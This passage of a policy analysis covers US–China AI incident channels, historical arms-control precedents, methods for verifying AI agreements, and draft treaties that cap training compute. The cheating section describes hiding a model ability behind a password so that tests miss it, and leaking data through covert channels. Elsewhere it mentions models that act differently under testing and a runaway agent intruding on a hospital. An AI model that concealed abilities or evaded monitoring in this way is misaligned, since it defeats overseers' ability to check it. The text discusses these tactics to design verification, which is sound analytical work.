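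That person then has to believe the message. American intelligence agencies do break into Chinese networks, so Washington could invent a story about a runaway agent to cover up a spying operation that the hospital had discovered. Beijing would reasonably ask for the agent's logs. The September agreement does not require the company to hand them over, and the company might refuse. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side may mistake a technical fault for an attack.

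### Older lines and older rules

The United States and the Soviet Union built up several arrangements for this kind of misunderstanding. The famous hotline was the simplest of them.

| | What it covers | When a side has to use it | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline, 1963** | Any urgent message between leaders | Never | Operators on duty day and night |
| **Accidents agreement, 1971** | Nuclear accidents and unexplained warnings | Immediately, if there is a risk of nuclear war | The hotline for urgent messages |
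| **Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972** | Dangerous behaviour by warships and military aircraft | Before dangerous exercises and after collisions | Naval attachés, with yearly meetings |
| **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987** | Missile launches and other treaty notices | On the dates each treaty sets | Permanent staff in both capitals |
| **US–China AI channel, 2026** | "AI incidents" | Undefined | Undefined |

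The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when some messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. It used teleprinters because written messages gave both sides time to translate and think. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to help and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. This worked without either side having to follow rules about incidents, but it relied on the Americans knowing what their own aircraft were doing and on operators in Moscow waiting for messages.

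The 1971 agreement is less well known but closer to what an AI channel needs. Each side must tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act in ways the other is less likely to misinterpret. An AI version could similarly require the two sides to warn each other, stop the agent involved and avoid hasty retaliation.

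Staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers routinely exchange notices about missile launches and arms control, so they know that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would continue to announce ballistic missile launches. The two countries had also started using the centres for warnings about cyber incidents in 2013, but delivering a complaint about a deliberate attack does not make the attacker stop. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres to send Russia a message about its interference in the American election. Russia received the message and continued to deny responsibility.

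China's record with crisis hotlines is worse. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and for hours the US ambassador in Beijing could not get Chinese officials to return calls. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

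One reason may be that Chinese officials are reluctant to speak before the leadership has settled on a position. Another is that Beijing uses silence to show anger. Some Chinese officers have also argued that crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. Beijing could make the same objection to an AI channel if it came to believe American laboratories were taking more risks because they could call afterwards.

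Routine military contacts can stop for political reasons too. In 1998 the two countries signed an agreement on maritime safety talks, but the meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and now take place twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest meeting was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

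### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, and Horowitz was running the Pentagon office responsible for that policy when the revised directive appeared in 2023.

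The 1972 agreement came after years in which American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea. It forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and requires commanders to use agreed signals and give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. It does not limit the number of warships or bar them from any part of the high seas. It is legally binding on both countries. It is also more enforceable than most of the rules for AI, because sailors can usually see and photograph a breach, and each navy knew that if it behaved recklessly, the other could do the same the next day. Harassment became less common, and the two navies kept holding yearly reviews through some of the worst periods of the Cold War.

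Horowitz and Scharre wanted similar rules for autonomous military systems, especially in the air and at sea. They worried that such a system might start a fight by accident, and that the other side could not tell what its owners had intended. A captain who steers too close to a rival's ship has chosen to do so, and the rival's crew can ask why by radio. If an uncrewed boat does the same, its owner may have ordered it, its software may have misclassified a wave as an obstacle, or it may have lost contact with its operators.

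The United States and China could agree that their uncrewed boats will keep a fixed distance from crewed ships, never point a weapon-guidance radar at them, show a particular light when sailing autonomously and turn away if they lose contact with their operators. Each navy would give the other a number to call about a boat that broke these rules. Other ships could detect most violations. The rule about the light is the weakest, because a navy could leave the light on while an officer steered the boat towards a target, and later blame the software. The agreement would therefore work better if each state accepted responsibility for everything its uncrewed boats did, whether or not anyone had ordered it.

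The United States and China already have a place to discuss such rules. At the Shanghai meeting, their navies reviewed an existing set of rules for encounters at sea and in the air. An annex on uncrewed craft would be a modest addition to those rules.

The same method is much harder to apply to the hospital in Chengdu. A warship has a flag, a position and a shape that sailors recognise, while an agent may run on rented computers in several countries and leave nothing to identify its owner. Navies also want to avoid collisions, but both governments want to keep entering each other's networks in secret, so they are very unlikely to agree to label every intrusion. They might agree to make developers mark the traffic of agents under test, so that a victim could trace a runaway agent to a company. Spies would not use the mark, and a victim could learn very little from its absence.

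### Whether a channel without rules helps

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the United States, thinks arms control is the wrong model for AI at this stage. At a Brookings discussion reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate arms control. He would start with standards, principles and guidelines. His argument weighs against waiting for a treaty but not against setting up a simple warning line.

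Chan proposes an even smaller first step, "selective sharing", in which the two governments would discuss a few incidents, using public information at first, and gradually expand the arrangement. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on how to contain a model during testing and how to evaluate systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks that September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, but that dialogue could still work as a confidence-building measure.

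The best argument for the channel is the contact it creates between officials, more than any rules it might produce. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. An official who has discussed a harmless break-in with a Chinese counterpart will know whom to call when something serious happens, and will have some idea whether that person tells the truth. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts in September as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

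Sceptics can point to the unanswered calls of 1999, 2001 and 2023, when the obstacle was political and better equipment would not have helped. A channel can also do some harm, because once it exists, a government may take the lack of a warning as evidence of intent. If the Chengdu hospital finds the intruder on Tuesday and no warning has come, Beijing may conclude that the attack was deliberate, when the company may not have noticed it yet or may have decided that the law did not require a report.

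The channel is still worth having, because both governments will want to contain most accidents. But it will work badly until each government hears about incidents from its own companies. Lee and Hedlin are right to treat this lack of reporting as the more urgent problem. It is also easier to fix, since Congress or the Chinese internet regulator could impose a reporting duty without the other country's consent. The two governments could also easily test whether anyone will answer, as Washington and Moscow did by testing their hotline every hour.

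## How compliance could be checked

A drone that attacks on its own can be physically identical to one that waits for an officer's approval, because the difference lies in the software. When state A's drones sank state B's patrol boat, B could prove that no officer had approved the attack only because it had intercepted a message. Without that message, B would have had the wreck, perhaps some drone fragments, and A's assurance that an officer had approved the attack.

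Verification is hard for every kind of AI, but much harder for weapons than for the large data centres where companies and governments train their models.

### Two missiles that looked alike

Arms inspectors have previously had to distinguish weapons that look alike. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two were hard to tell apart from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, and inspectors did not have to open a missile or learn how its warhead worked.

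The method succeeded because warheads emit neutrons regardless of what their owner claims, and because a trained inspector from either country would get the same reading. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers can study the inside of a neural network, but their methods are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

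Software is easy to copy and change. An inspector who finds a permitted model on a drone learns little about what the drone will run next week, since the inspected state can load a different model in minutes. If the state promises to delete a banned model, it can show an empty disk but cannot easily prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

Satellites are less useful for checking compliance with AI agreements than they were for missile agreements. Until 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union checked their nuclear arms agreements mostly with satellites and other methods that needed no help from the other side. A satellite can also photograph a data centre and give a rough idea of its size, but it can't show whether the chips inside are forecasting the weather or training a model to attack computer networks.

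### Starting with the chips

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, builds its proposals around chips. Making an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, and only compute depends on scarce physical objects that inspectors can count. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. Governments could keep a register of these chips and their owners, and some draft treaties rely on similar methods.

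The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can spread one training run over many small data centres, that better algorithms quickly get more out of each chip, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work in easier ones.

On these assumptions, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. They think a crash programme covering a few important data centres might take about a year, and wider coverage one to three years. These are rough estimates for a system that nobody had built, and they assume that rival governments would cooperate.

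### Recording what a data centre does

Suppose A and B agree not to train models on instructions for making nerve agents. A doesn't want to show B its training data or methods. B doesn't want to show A its tests for banned material, because A could then disguise the material to pass them.

B's inspectors first check that the machines and cables in the data centre match A's declaration, then install seals, cameras and other sensors that would reveal tampering. They return when A replaces broken chips, when B demands a visit, and sometimes at random. Harack and colleagues expect these visits to give away little, because a person walking through a data centre sees mainly racks and cables. They advise governments to keep data centres away from weapons sites, so that inspectors don't see anything else sensitive.

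While A trains its model, the equipment produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from A's files. B cannot work out a file from its string, but changing the file even slightly would give a different string. A can therefore keep its files secret and send B only the strings. If A later reveals a file, B can repeat the calculation to confirm that the file is the original.

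Two kinds of hardware could produce the commitments. The first is chips with **confidential computing**, which some advanced designs, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, already offer. These chips protect code and data from outsiders during processing, and they use a secret key inside the chip to sign a statement of what code they are running. B can check the signature from abroad. In this scheme, the chips would also commit to the data used in a training run and the resulting model.

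The alternative is new **network hardware** outside the AI chips, placed between groups of dozens or hundreds of chips. It would save a full copy of the traffic for A and send commitments to B. It would work with older chips and with chips that one side distrusts, but it would not record what happened within each group because the volume of data there is probably too large.

With either kind, B has only a set of strings that A must later match, and cannot yet tell whether A has obeyed the rule.

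### The neutral data centre

A must now submit its records without showing them to B. Harack and colleagues propose a second data centre, preferably in a neutral country, that both states would inspect, guard and monitor. A sends its encrypted training records there, and B sends its tests.

The computers at the neutral site first recalculate the commitments and compare them with the strings that B already holds, which would expose any record that A had altered or left out. They then run B's tests on A's data, using confidential computing so that neither state can read the other's files. Both states receive the result, which could be just a pass or a fail, and the computers delete A's data. B learns whether its tests found nerve agent instructions, but not what else A used to train the model or how the training worked.

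Once A has committed to all of its records, B may be able to test a random sample that A could not have prepared for, rather than every record. If one record in 100 breaks the rule, a sample of 300 will contain at least one violation about 95% of the time, though B's test must still recognise it.

Some results will be unclear and need human judgement. An assessor could examine the evidence inside the neutral site and report a single yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that observers can see from far away. But nobody can wipe an assessor's memory as they would a computer's, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning assessors from working for governments or major AI companies for some years afterwards. They also consider making assessors live in isolation for years, which they admit would be unworkable in most cases.

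### How each side could cheat

A's simplest option is to train the banned model somewhere else, in a secret data centre or on powerful gaming chips that the agreement exempts. B can look for unexplained electricity use, track chip sales and use its spies. It can also compare the number of chips A owns with the number A has accounted for. If A owns a million registered chips and has accounted for 950,000, at most 50,000 are available for secret work, unless A also has a secret chip factory.

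A could also attack the recording equipment. If its engineers extracted the secret key from a chip, they could sign false statements about what the chip had done. Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and A owns the building where the chips are kept. The seals and cameras are there to guard against such attacks. The two states could also run confidential computing and network hardware side by side, so A would have to defeat both. Even then, A might smuggle in a tiny transmitter, or hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise.

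A state could evade rules about what a model can do, rather than what went into training it, by hiding an ability. State A could train its model to reveal the ability only when somebody enters a password. The cryptographic commitments would still match, and state B would find nothing wrong in its tests. To catch this, B would also have to examine the training code and data.

B could also cheat by submitting a "test" that searches A's files for military secrets and encodes what it finds in a series of passes and fails. A can insist on reading the code first, but the test is only useful if B keeps some of its content hidden. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could run further tests on the other's hidden tests, using published ones as a reference, but they leave it to future research to show whether this would work.

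Both states also have to trust the chips. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can search all of it for a hidden circuit without destroying it. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical, so taking a few apart does not show that the rest are safe. This would be a serious problem for China if the scheme relied on American chips. Inspectors can examine simpler, older chips, or the two states could make them together. That is a strong argument for using the network hardware, which may not need the most advanced chips.

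### What states would still have to build

When the Oxford report appeared, nobody had built a neutral data centre of this kind, or network hardware that could make the commitments. Harack and colleagues are not certain that such a data centre is possible. It would hold some of the most valuable secrets of two rival states, and at the time no civilian AI data centre was thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable government. Cutting the site off from all networks would make it safer, but the two states could hardly monitor it from home. Either state might also want the right to erase everything there if it feared a raid, or a seizure by the host country.

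The scheme also cannot, by itself, check work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send or receive hidden data through them. This limitation matters more now that many models work as agents. The method suits training inside a closed data centre much better than supervising an agent that spends hours working on other people's computers.

Armies also object that inspectors would learn where their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest, as a highly speculative idea, that both sides could inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container and seal it, after which A could hide it anywhere while it kept sending commitments. B might still try to find the container by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing when the container's sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors might prevent this.

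### Why weapons are harder to check

The report estimates that after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules for data centres but could verify rules for AI in weapons only to a limited extent. A data centre stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and can send out a constant stream of cryptographic commitments. A drone moves around, may have to stay silent, and has little spare computing power or storage. Disclosing almost any detail of its design could also help an enemy defeat it.

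A could try to demonstrate several different things about its drones.

| **What A would show** | **How** | **Main weakness** |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot fire the weapon | Inspectors confirm that nothing connects it to the trigger | A distant computer could send the firing signal |
| The drone lacks the computing power for full autonomy | Inspectors examine its processor, memory and power supply | The inspection exposes the design, and A could fit better parts later |
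| The drone carries an approved model | A chip reports the model's fingerprint, a commitment calculated from the model | The hardware is speculative, and each software update needs a new check |
| The drone obeys limits on its use | A chip shuts it down if it breaks a rule | Armies may not tolerate a weapon that can switch itself off in battle |
| An officer approved each attack | A keeps sealed logs and opens them later | A log can be false from the start |

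Logs are the most practical of these because they need no speculative technology. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of them in 2013. In the patrol boat case, the officer's console would record who was on duty, what the screen showed and when the officer approved the attack. A would keep the record and send a cryptographic commitment to it to a neutral body. A could combine each day's commitments into one string so that their number wouldn't reveal how many drones it was flying.

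After the sinking, B could demand the record for 14:05. A would have to produce one that matched its earlier commitment, so it could not invent an approval afterwards. If B could show that the drone was A's, a missing record would count against A.

But a commitment proves only that nobody has changed the record since A made it. Software could enter the officer's code automatically, or A could leave some of its drones out of the system. An officer could also approve every target without reviewing it. The rushed checks that Israeli officers described for Lavender could have produced a flawless log of human approvals.

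Letting B read the log is also a problem, because it would show what A's sensors can see and how its officers make decisions. A computer at a neutral site could check in private whether an approval came before the shot. It would have much more trouble judging whether the expected civilian deaths were proportionate, and a human assessor who judged this would learn military secrets. A might agree to open its logs several years later, when its tactics were out of date. That could still deter some abuses, although B may not trust a state that delays for so long.

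Inspection after an incident gives B a source of evidence that A does not control. If B recovers enough of the drone, which in this case may be at the bottom of the sea, its engineers can look for a link between the AI and the trigger. They could also compare the fingerprint of the model on board with the approved one, but this would require hardware that nobody is known to have built. The fingerprint would have to survive the crash, while A would want the crash to make the model itself unreadable so that B could not steal it.

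Even an intact drone would show only that it could attack without an officer, not that it did so in this attack. Logs and wreckage are therefore more useful together. If the wreckage proves that the drone could act alone and A cannot produce a log for the attack, B has a reasonable case, though A can still say that its equipment failed.

### When cheating pays

No method will catch every violation, so states have to decide how much detection is enough. Let *p* be the chance that A is caught, *G* its gain from undetected cheating and *L* its loss if caught, with *G* and *L* both measured against what A would get by keeping the agreement. On average, cheating brings A (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This is more than zero, so cheating pays, when

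*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

In a hypothetical case where *G* is 8 and *L* is 2, the chance of detection must reach 80% to remove the incentive to cheat. If *L* rises to 12, 40% is enough. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for weaker inspection.

The formula applies only if A loses its whole gain when caught. This is often unrealistic for AI, because A may have trained the model and copied it by the time B finds out. If A keeps the gain and suffers only the penalty, it benefits from cheating when *p* is below *G*/*L*. With *L* at 12, the chance of detection must then be about 67% to deter A. With *L* at 2, even certain detection would not deter it. B therefore needs to catch A before the gain becomes permanent.

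B's task is easier if a violation has to continue for a long time. An inspection with a 30% chance of catching A each year has a 66% chance of catching it over three years. False alarms make B's task harder, because they punish A even when it complies. If A faces a 10% risk of a false accusation that carries the same penalty of 12, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 40% to 46%. Tests of AI models can be ambiguous, so this risk is hard to avoid.

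The loss *L* depends on what B does after it catches A. If B learned of the violation from a spy in A's laboratory, it may stay silent to protect the spy, and A then loses nothing. An agreement can set up some of the penalty in advance. If A keeps many of its chips in a neutral data centre, it risks losing them when it breaks the agreement. Chips could also require an electronic licence that is renewed regularly and that B helps to issue. Both arrangements increase *L*, but A must first agree to give B that power.

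### Inspection that reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states usually refuse to raise *p* by letting inspectors go everywhere. An inspector who can see whether A is cheating may also see where A is weak. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter A from cheating, but not so much that B would rather use the information to attack or outbuild A than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if B needs to see more than A can safely reveal.

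Suppose, for illustration, that A can tolerate inspections that give B up to a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and that anything more intrusive would expose too many secrets. With a penalty of 2, B needs an 80% chance of detection, so no deal is possible. With a penalty of 12, B needs 40%, and the two states can agree on any level between 40% and 50%. An online appendix by Coe and Vaynman shows that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

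Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They could not agree on aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Checking the factories would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how small its military stocks were.

In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman, but it still blocked the inspections that could have proved this.

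The INF Treaty succeeded after the two sides narrowed the inspections. The United States first proposed visits to almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its factories on those terms. The later plan relied partly on a sensor that identified banned missiles as they left a single Soviet plant, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

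The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman examined only a few negotiations within them, so the figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Their explanation still fits AI well. AI chips resemble the aircraft factories more than the battleships, because the same chips can serve civilian and military purposes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this overlap affects arms control. Harack and colleagues cite it as an example of work that judged AI verification politically infeasible without considering methods that keep data private.

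### What privacy-preserving methods change

Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that if inspection revealed only whether A was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because A would have no reason to refuse perfect monitoring. The neutral data centre is meant to come close to this kind of inspection. If it raised the level of detection A could tolerate from 50% to 90%, the two states could reach an agreement even with the small penalty.

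It would also reduce the need to trust a neutral inspector. In principle, a third party could see everything and report only violations, but states worry that it will be biased or that their rival will infiltrate it, as happened in Iraq. A and B would instead rely largely on machines that both had examined. A zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves a fact without revealing the data behind it, might one day remove the need to send data to a neutral site, but in 2025 it required far too much computing power for large-scale use.

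These methods do not help B find a data centre that A has not declared. To find one, B may have to search military bases, where the conflict between transparency and security remains just as severe. States may also leave a right to demand such searches unused, as they long did under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Private computation is also limited to testing rules that programmers can turn into code. A computer can search training data for nerve agent recipes or check that a log contains an approval, but it can't easily determine whether the officer who gave the approval had real control over the attack. For weapons such as drones, somebody must also confirm that the data came from the weapon being checked, which again requires physical inspection.

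B could publish a failed test at the neutral data centre without exposing a source, which is an advantage over a spy's report. Other governments would also find it harder to dismiss a result from machines that A had approved. B would still have to persuade them to act on it, or be strong enough to punish A alone.

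## Draft treaties to limit AI development

States can check a data centre more easily than a drone, so some researchers want treaties to apply during a model's training, before an army or anyone else can use it. Three drafts from 2024 and 2025 range from a general framework to a ban on training more capable models. Researchers wrote all three, and no state has joined any of them.

### A framework first, rules later

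*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, is the most gradual of these plans. It suggests that states first agree on an objective, some principles and a regular conference of the parties, and then negotiate detailed protocols, which each state could sign separately. The paper lists nine possible subjects, including access to AI in poorer countries, concentration of power and military use.

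The first proposed protocol would cover public safety and security, because the harm could be catastrophic, might come within a few years, and every state wants to avoid it. The protocol would sort AI systems by the danger they pose to the whole world. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules. Developers of systems with manageable risk would need a licence that met international standards. More dangerous systems could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones until better safety methods were available. A political council would set the boundaries with advice from a scientific commission, an agency would monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

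This design could work in different futures. If researchers learned to control AI well, most models would need only light rules. If models improved quickly but methods of controlling them did not, even the joint laboratory would have to limit its work.

However, the categories depend on a risk that nobody can yet measure. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that nuclear plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but they have no comparable data on models escaping human control. The researchers would therefore use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. A state whose model fell into the forbidden category would surely dispute which estimates were reasonable.

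Adopting a general convention first and binding limits later is also risky. States protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, objects that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential. Finke would impose limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later. The CIGI paper partly meets this objection by asking states to adopt the convention and the safety protocol as soon as possible, but it does not explain how to make them hurry.

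### A treaty that lets testers call a halt

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviews earlier proposals and drafts the provisions of a "conditional" treaty. Most of the proposals it reviews apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a regulator can estimate the amount before training begins, when the model's capabilities are still unknown.

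The thresholds in the reviewed proposals range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The highest is also the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI safety institutes set the compute threshold. The institutes would test each model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones. It would make no exception for a joint international laboratory, where the CIGI plan would put its more dangerous systems.

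Under the draft treaty, developers are meant to convince the institutes that a model is safe enough, but they must pause only if an institute determines that it is not. Many tests will be inconclusive, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty might therefore halt nearly every project above the threshold if doubt were enough to stop one, but very few if an institute had to prove danger.

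Rival states would also have to trust each other's testers. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would need to accept each other's results. China and the United States would then each depend on the other's agency to stop the other's companies. When the paper appeared, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

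### A ban on the road to superintelligence

The strictest draft, from November 2025, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce such a system, so the draft sets low limits on all large training runs.

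| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10<sup>22</sup>** | No approval needed |
| **10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>** | Approval and monitoring |
| **More than 10<sup>24</sup>** | Banned |
| **More than 10<sup>23</sup> to retrain a model that predates the agreement** | Banned |

Developers had already trained models above the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations when it was proposed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Under the treaty, companies could keep running these models but could not develop them much further.

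An executive council, at first with only the United States and China as members, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would do the daily work. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a facility it had declared to that body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The technical body would monitor the chips' use through inspectors, cameras and power meters, and operators would have to switch off any chips it could not monitor adequately. The body would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

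The draft also restricts some research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues are reluctant to restrict research but think a compute limit would fail otherwise, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take about 10<sup>22</sup> in four years, and developers could train it with almost no oversight.

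### One training run under the draft

Suppose state A has joined the agreement but has no seat on the council. Its defence ministry owns 1,000 H100 chips and wants to train a model to interpret drone footage and intercepted radio messages, using 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. At the paper's assumed speed, training would take about six days.

The ministry must first declare the building and accept monitoring there. Before training, it must report its code, its data and the planned number of operations. An American and a Chinese inspector then check on site that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must approve the training run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors may not take data away, but the technical body passes information about the run to the American and Chinese governments. It can also ask for copies of the model and order a pause if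 the model shows worrying abilities.

Few armies would let two foreign powers examine their drone footage. The draft does not exempt military computing, but it allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. These provisions would help with everyday chip monitoring but are hard to reconcile with the rule that both inspectors must be present to approve a run of this size.

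The ministry has easier options. It could download a powerful model that predates the agreement and retrain it with up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, though it would need approval to use more than 10<sup>22</sup>. Using all 10<sup>23</sup> would take its chips just over a day, and the ministry would be starting from a model far more capable than any it could build under the agreement. It could also cheat by running the original project on 16 chips, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring. The training would take about a year, and the technical body might never notice.

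If a ministry in state A secretly trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and state B became suspicious, B could demand an explanation. A would have 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to answer it. B could then ask for an inspection, and if the council agreed, A would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council could order closer monitoring, make A give up hardware or call for sanctions.

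Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence could also take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. These should be a last resort and, except in an emergency, should follow measures such as sanctions. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. Other parties would agree not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

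These procedures would work much less well against the two most important parties, the United States and China. Council decisions need consensus, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger here because blocking a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters vote. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries also to investigate each other independently, using their own intelligence services and everything the technical body collects. This might expose a secret project, but neither country could send inspectors to an undeclared site without the other's consent.

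| | CIGI convention | Conditional treaty | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the rules** | Assessed risk | A compute threshold, still to be set | Fixed compute thresholds |
| **Who can stop a project** | The parties, under standards set by joint institutions | National governments, on the advice of AI safety institutes | American or Chinese inspectors, or the technical body |
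| **Military models** | Possibly a separate protocol | Ideally covered | Covered, with less intrusive checks at sensitive sites |

The paper proposing the superintelligence agreement concedes that it would have drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over computing and research. Restrictions might last for decades, and secret projects could still defeat them. The paper argues that these drawbacks are acceptable because even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable.

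Part of the draft is also out of date. It allows existing models to stay in use because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence themselves. Models have since become far better at working on their own. An agreement signed now would probably have to control what companies do with the models they already have, which the draft acknowledges would require more intrusive monitoring.

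### When a state wants to leave

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. As Finke explains, it had a 15-year term, which the parties could extend by five years. Either side could withdraw earlier with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

Six months was a short time in the nuclear arms race. A new missile submarine takes years to build, and a country that started late would still have had thousands of warheads to deter an attack. AI development moves much faster. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months.

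Suppose the superintelligence agreement had START's withdrawal clause, and country A gave notice on 1 January. A could not start a banned training run until 1 July, but it could prepare data, code and buildings in the meantime. With 100,000 H100s, it could then complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. If country B gave notice a day after A, it could start training a day after A. But if B's government took two months to decide, A would gain a two-month lead, which would have mattered little in a race to build submarines but is more than a quarter of the present gap in AI between the United States and China.

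A long notice period for withdrawal can also keep compliant states bound by a treaty when they need to leave it. Finke mainly worries that a country outside the treaty will buy enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre. If parties had to give six months' notice, they could still be bound when the data centre opened. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

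Scher and colleagues worry more about the state that leaves, so their draft requires 12 months' notice, during which that state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other parties could still take protective actions against it afterwards. This would make withdrawal much safer for everyone else, but a government that believed its survival was at stake would be unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave these out of the withdrawal rules.

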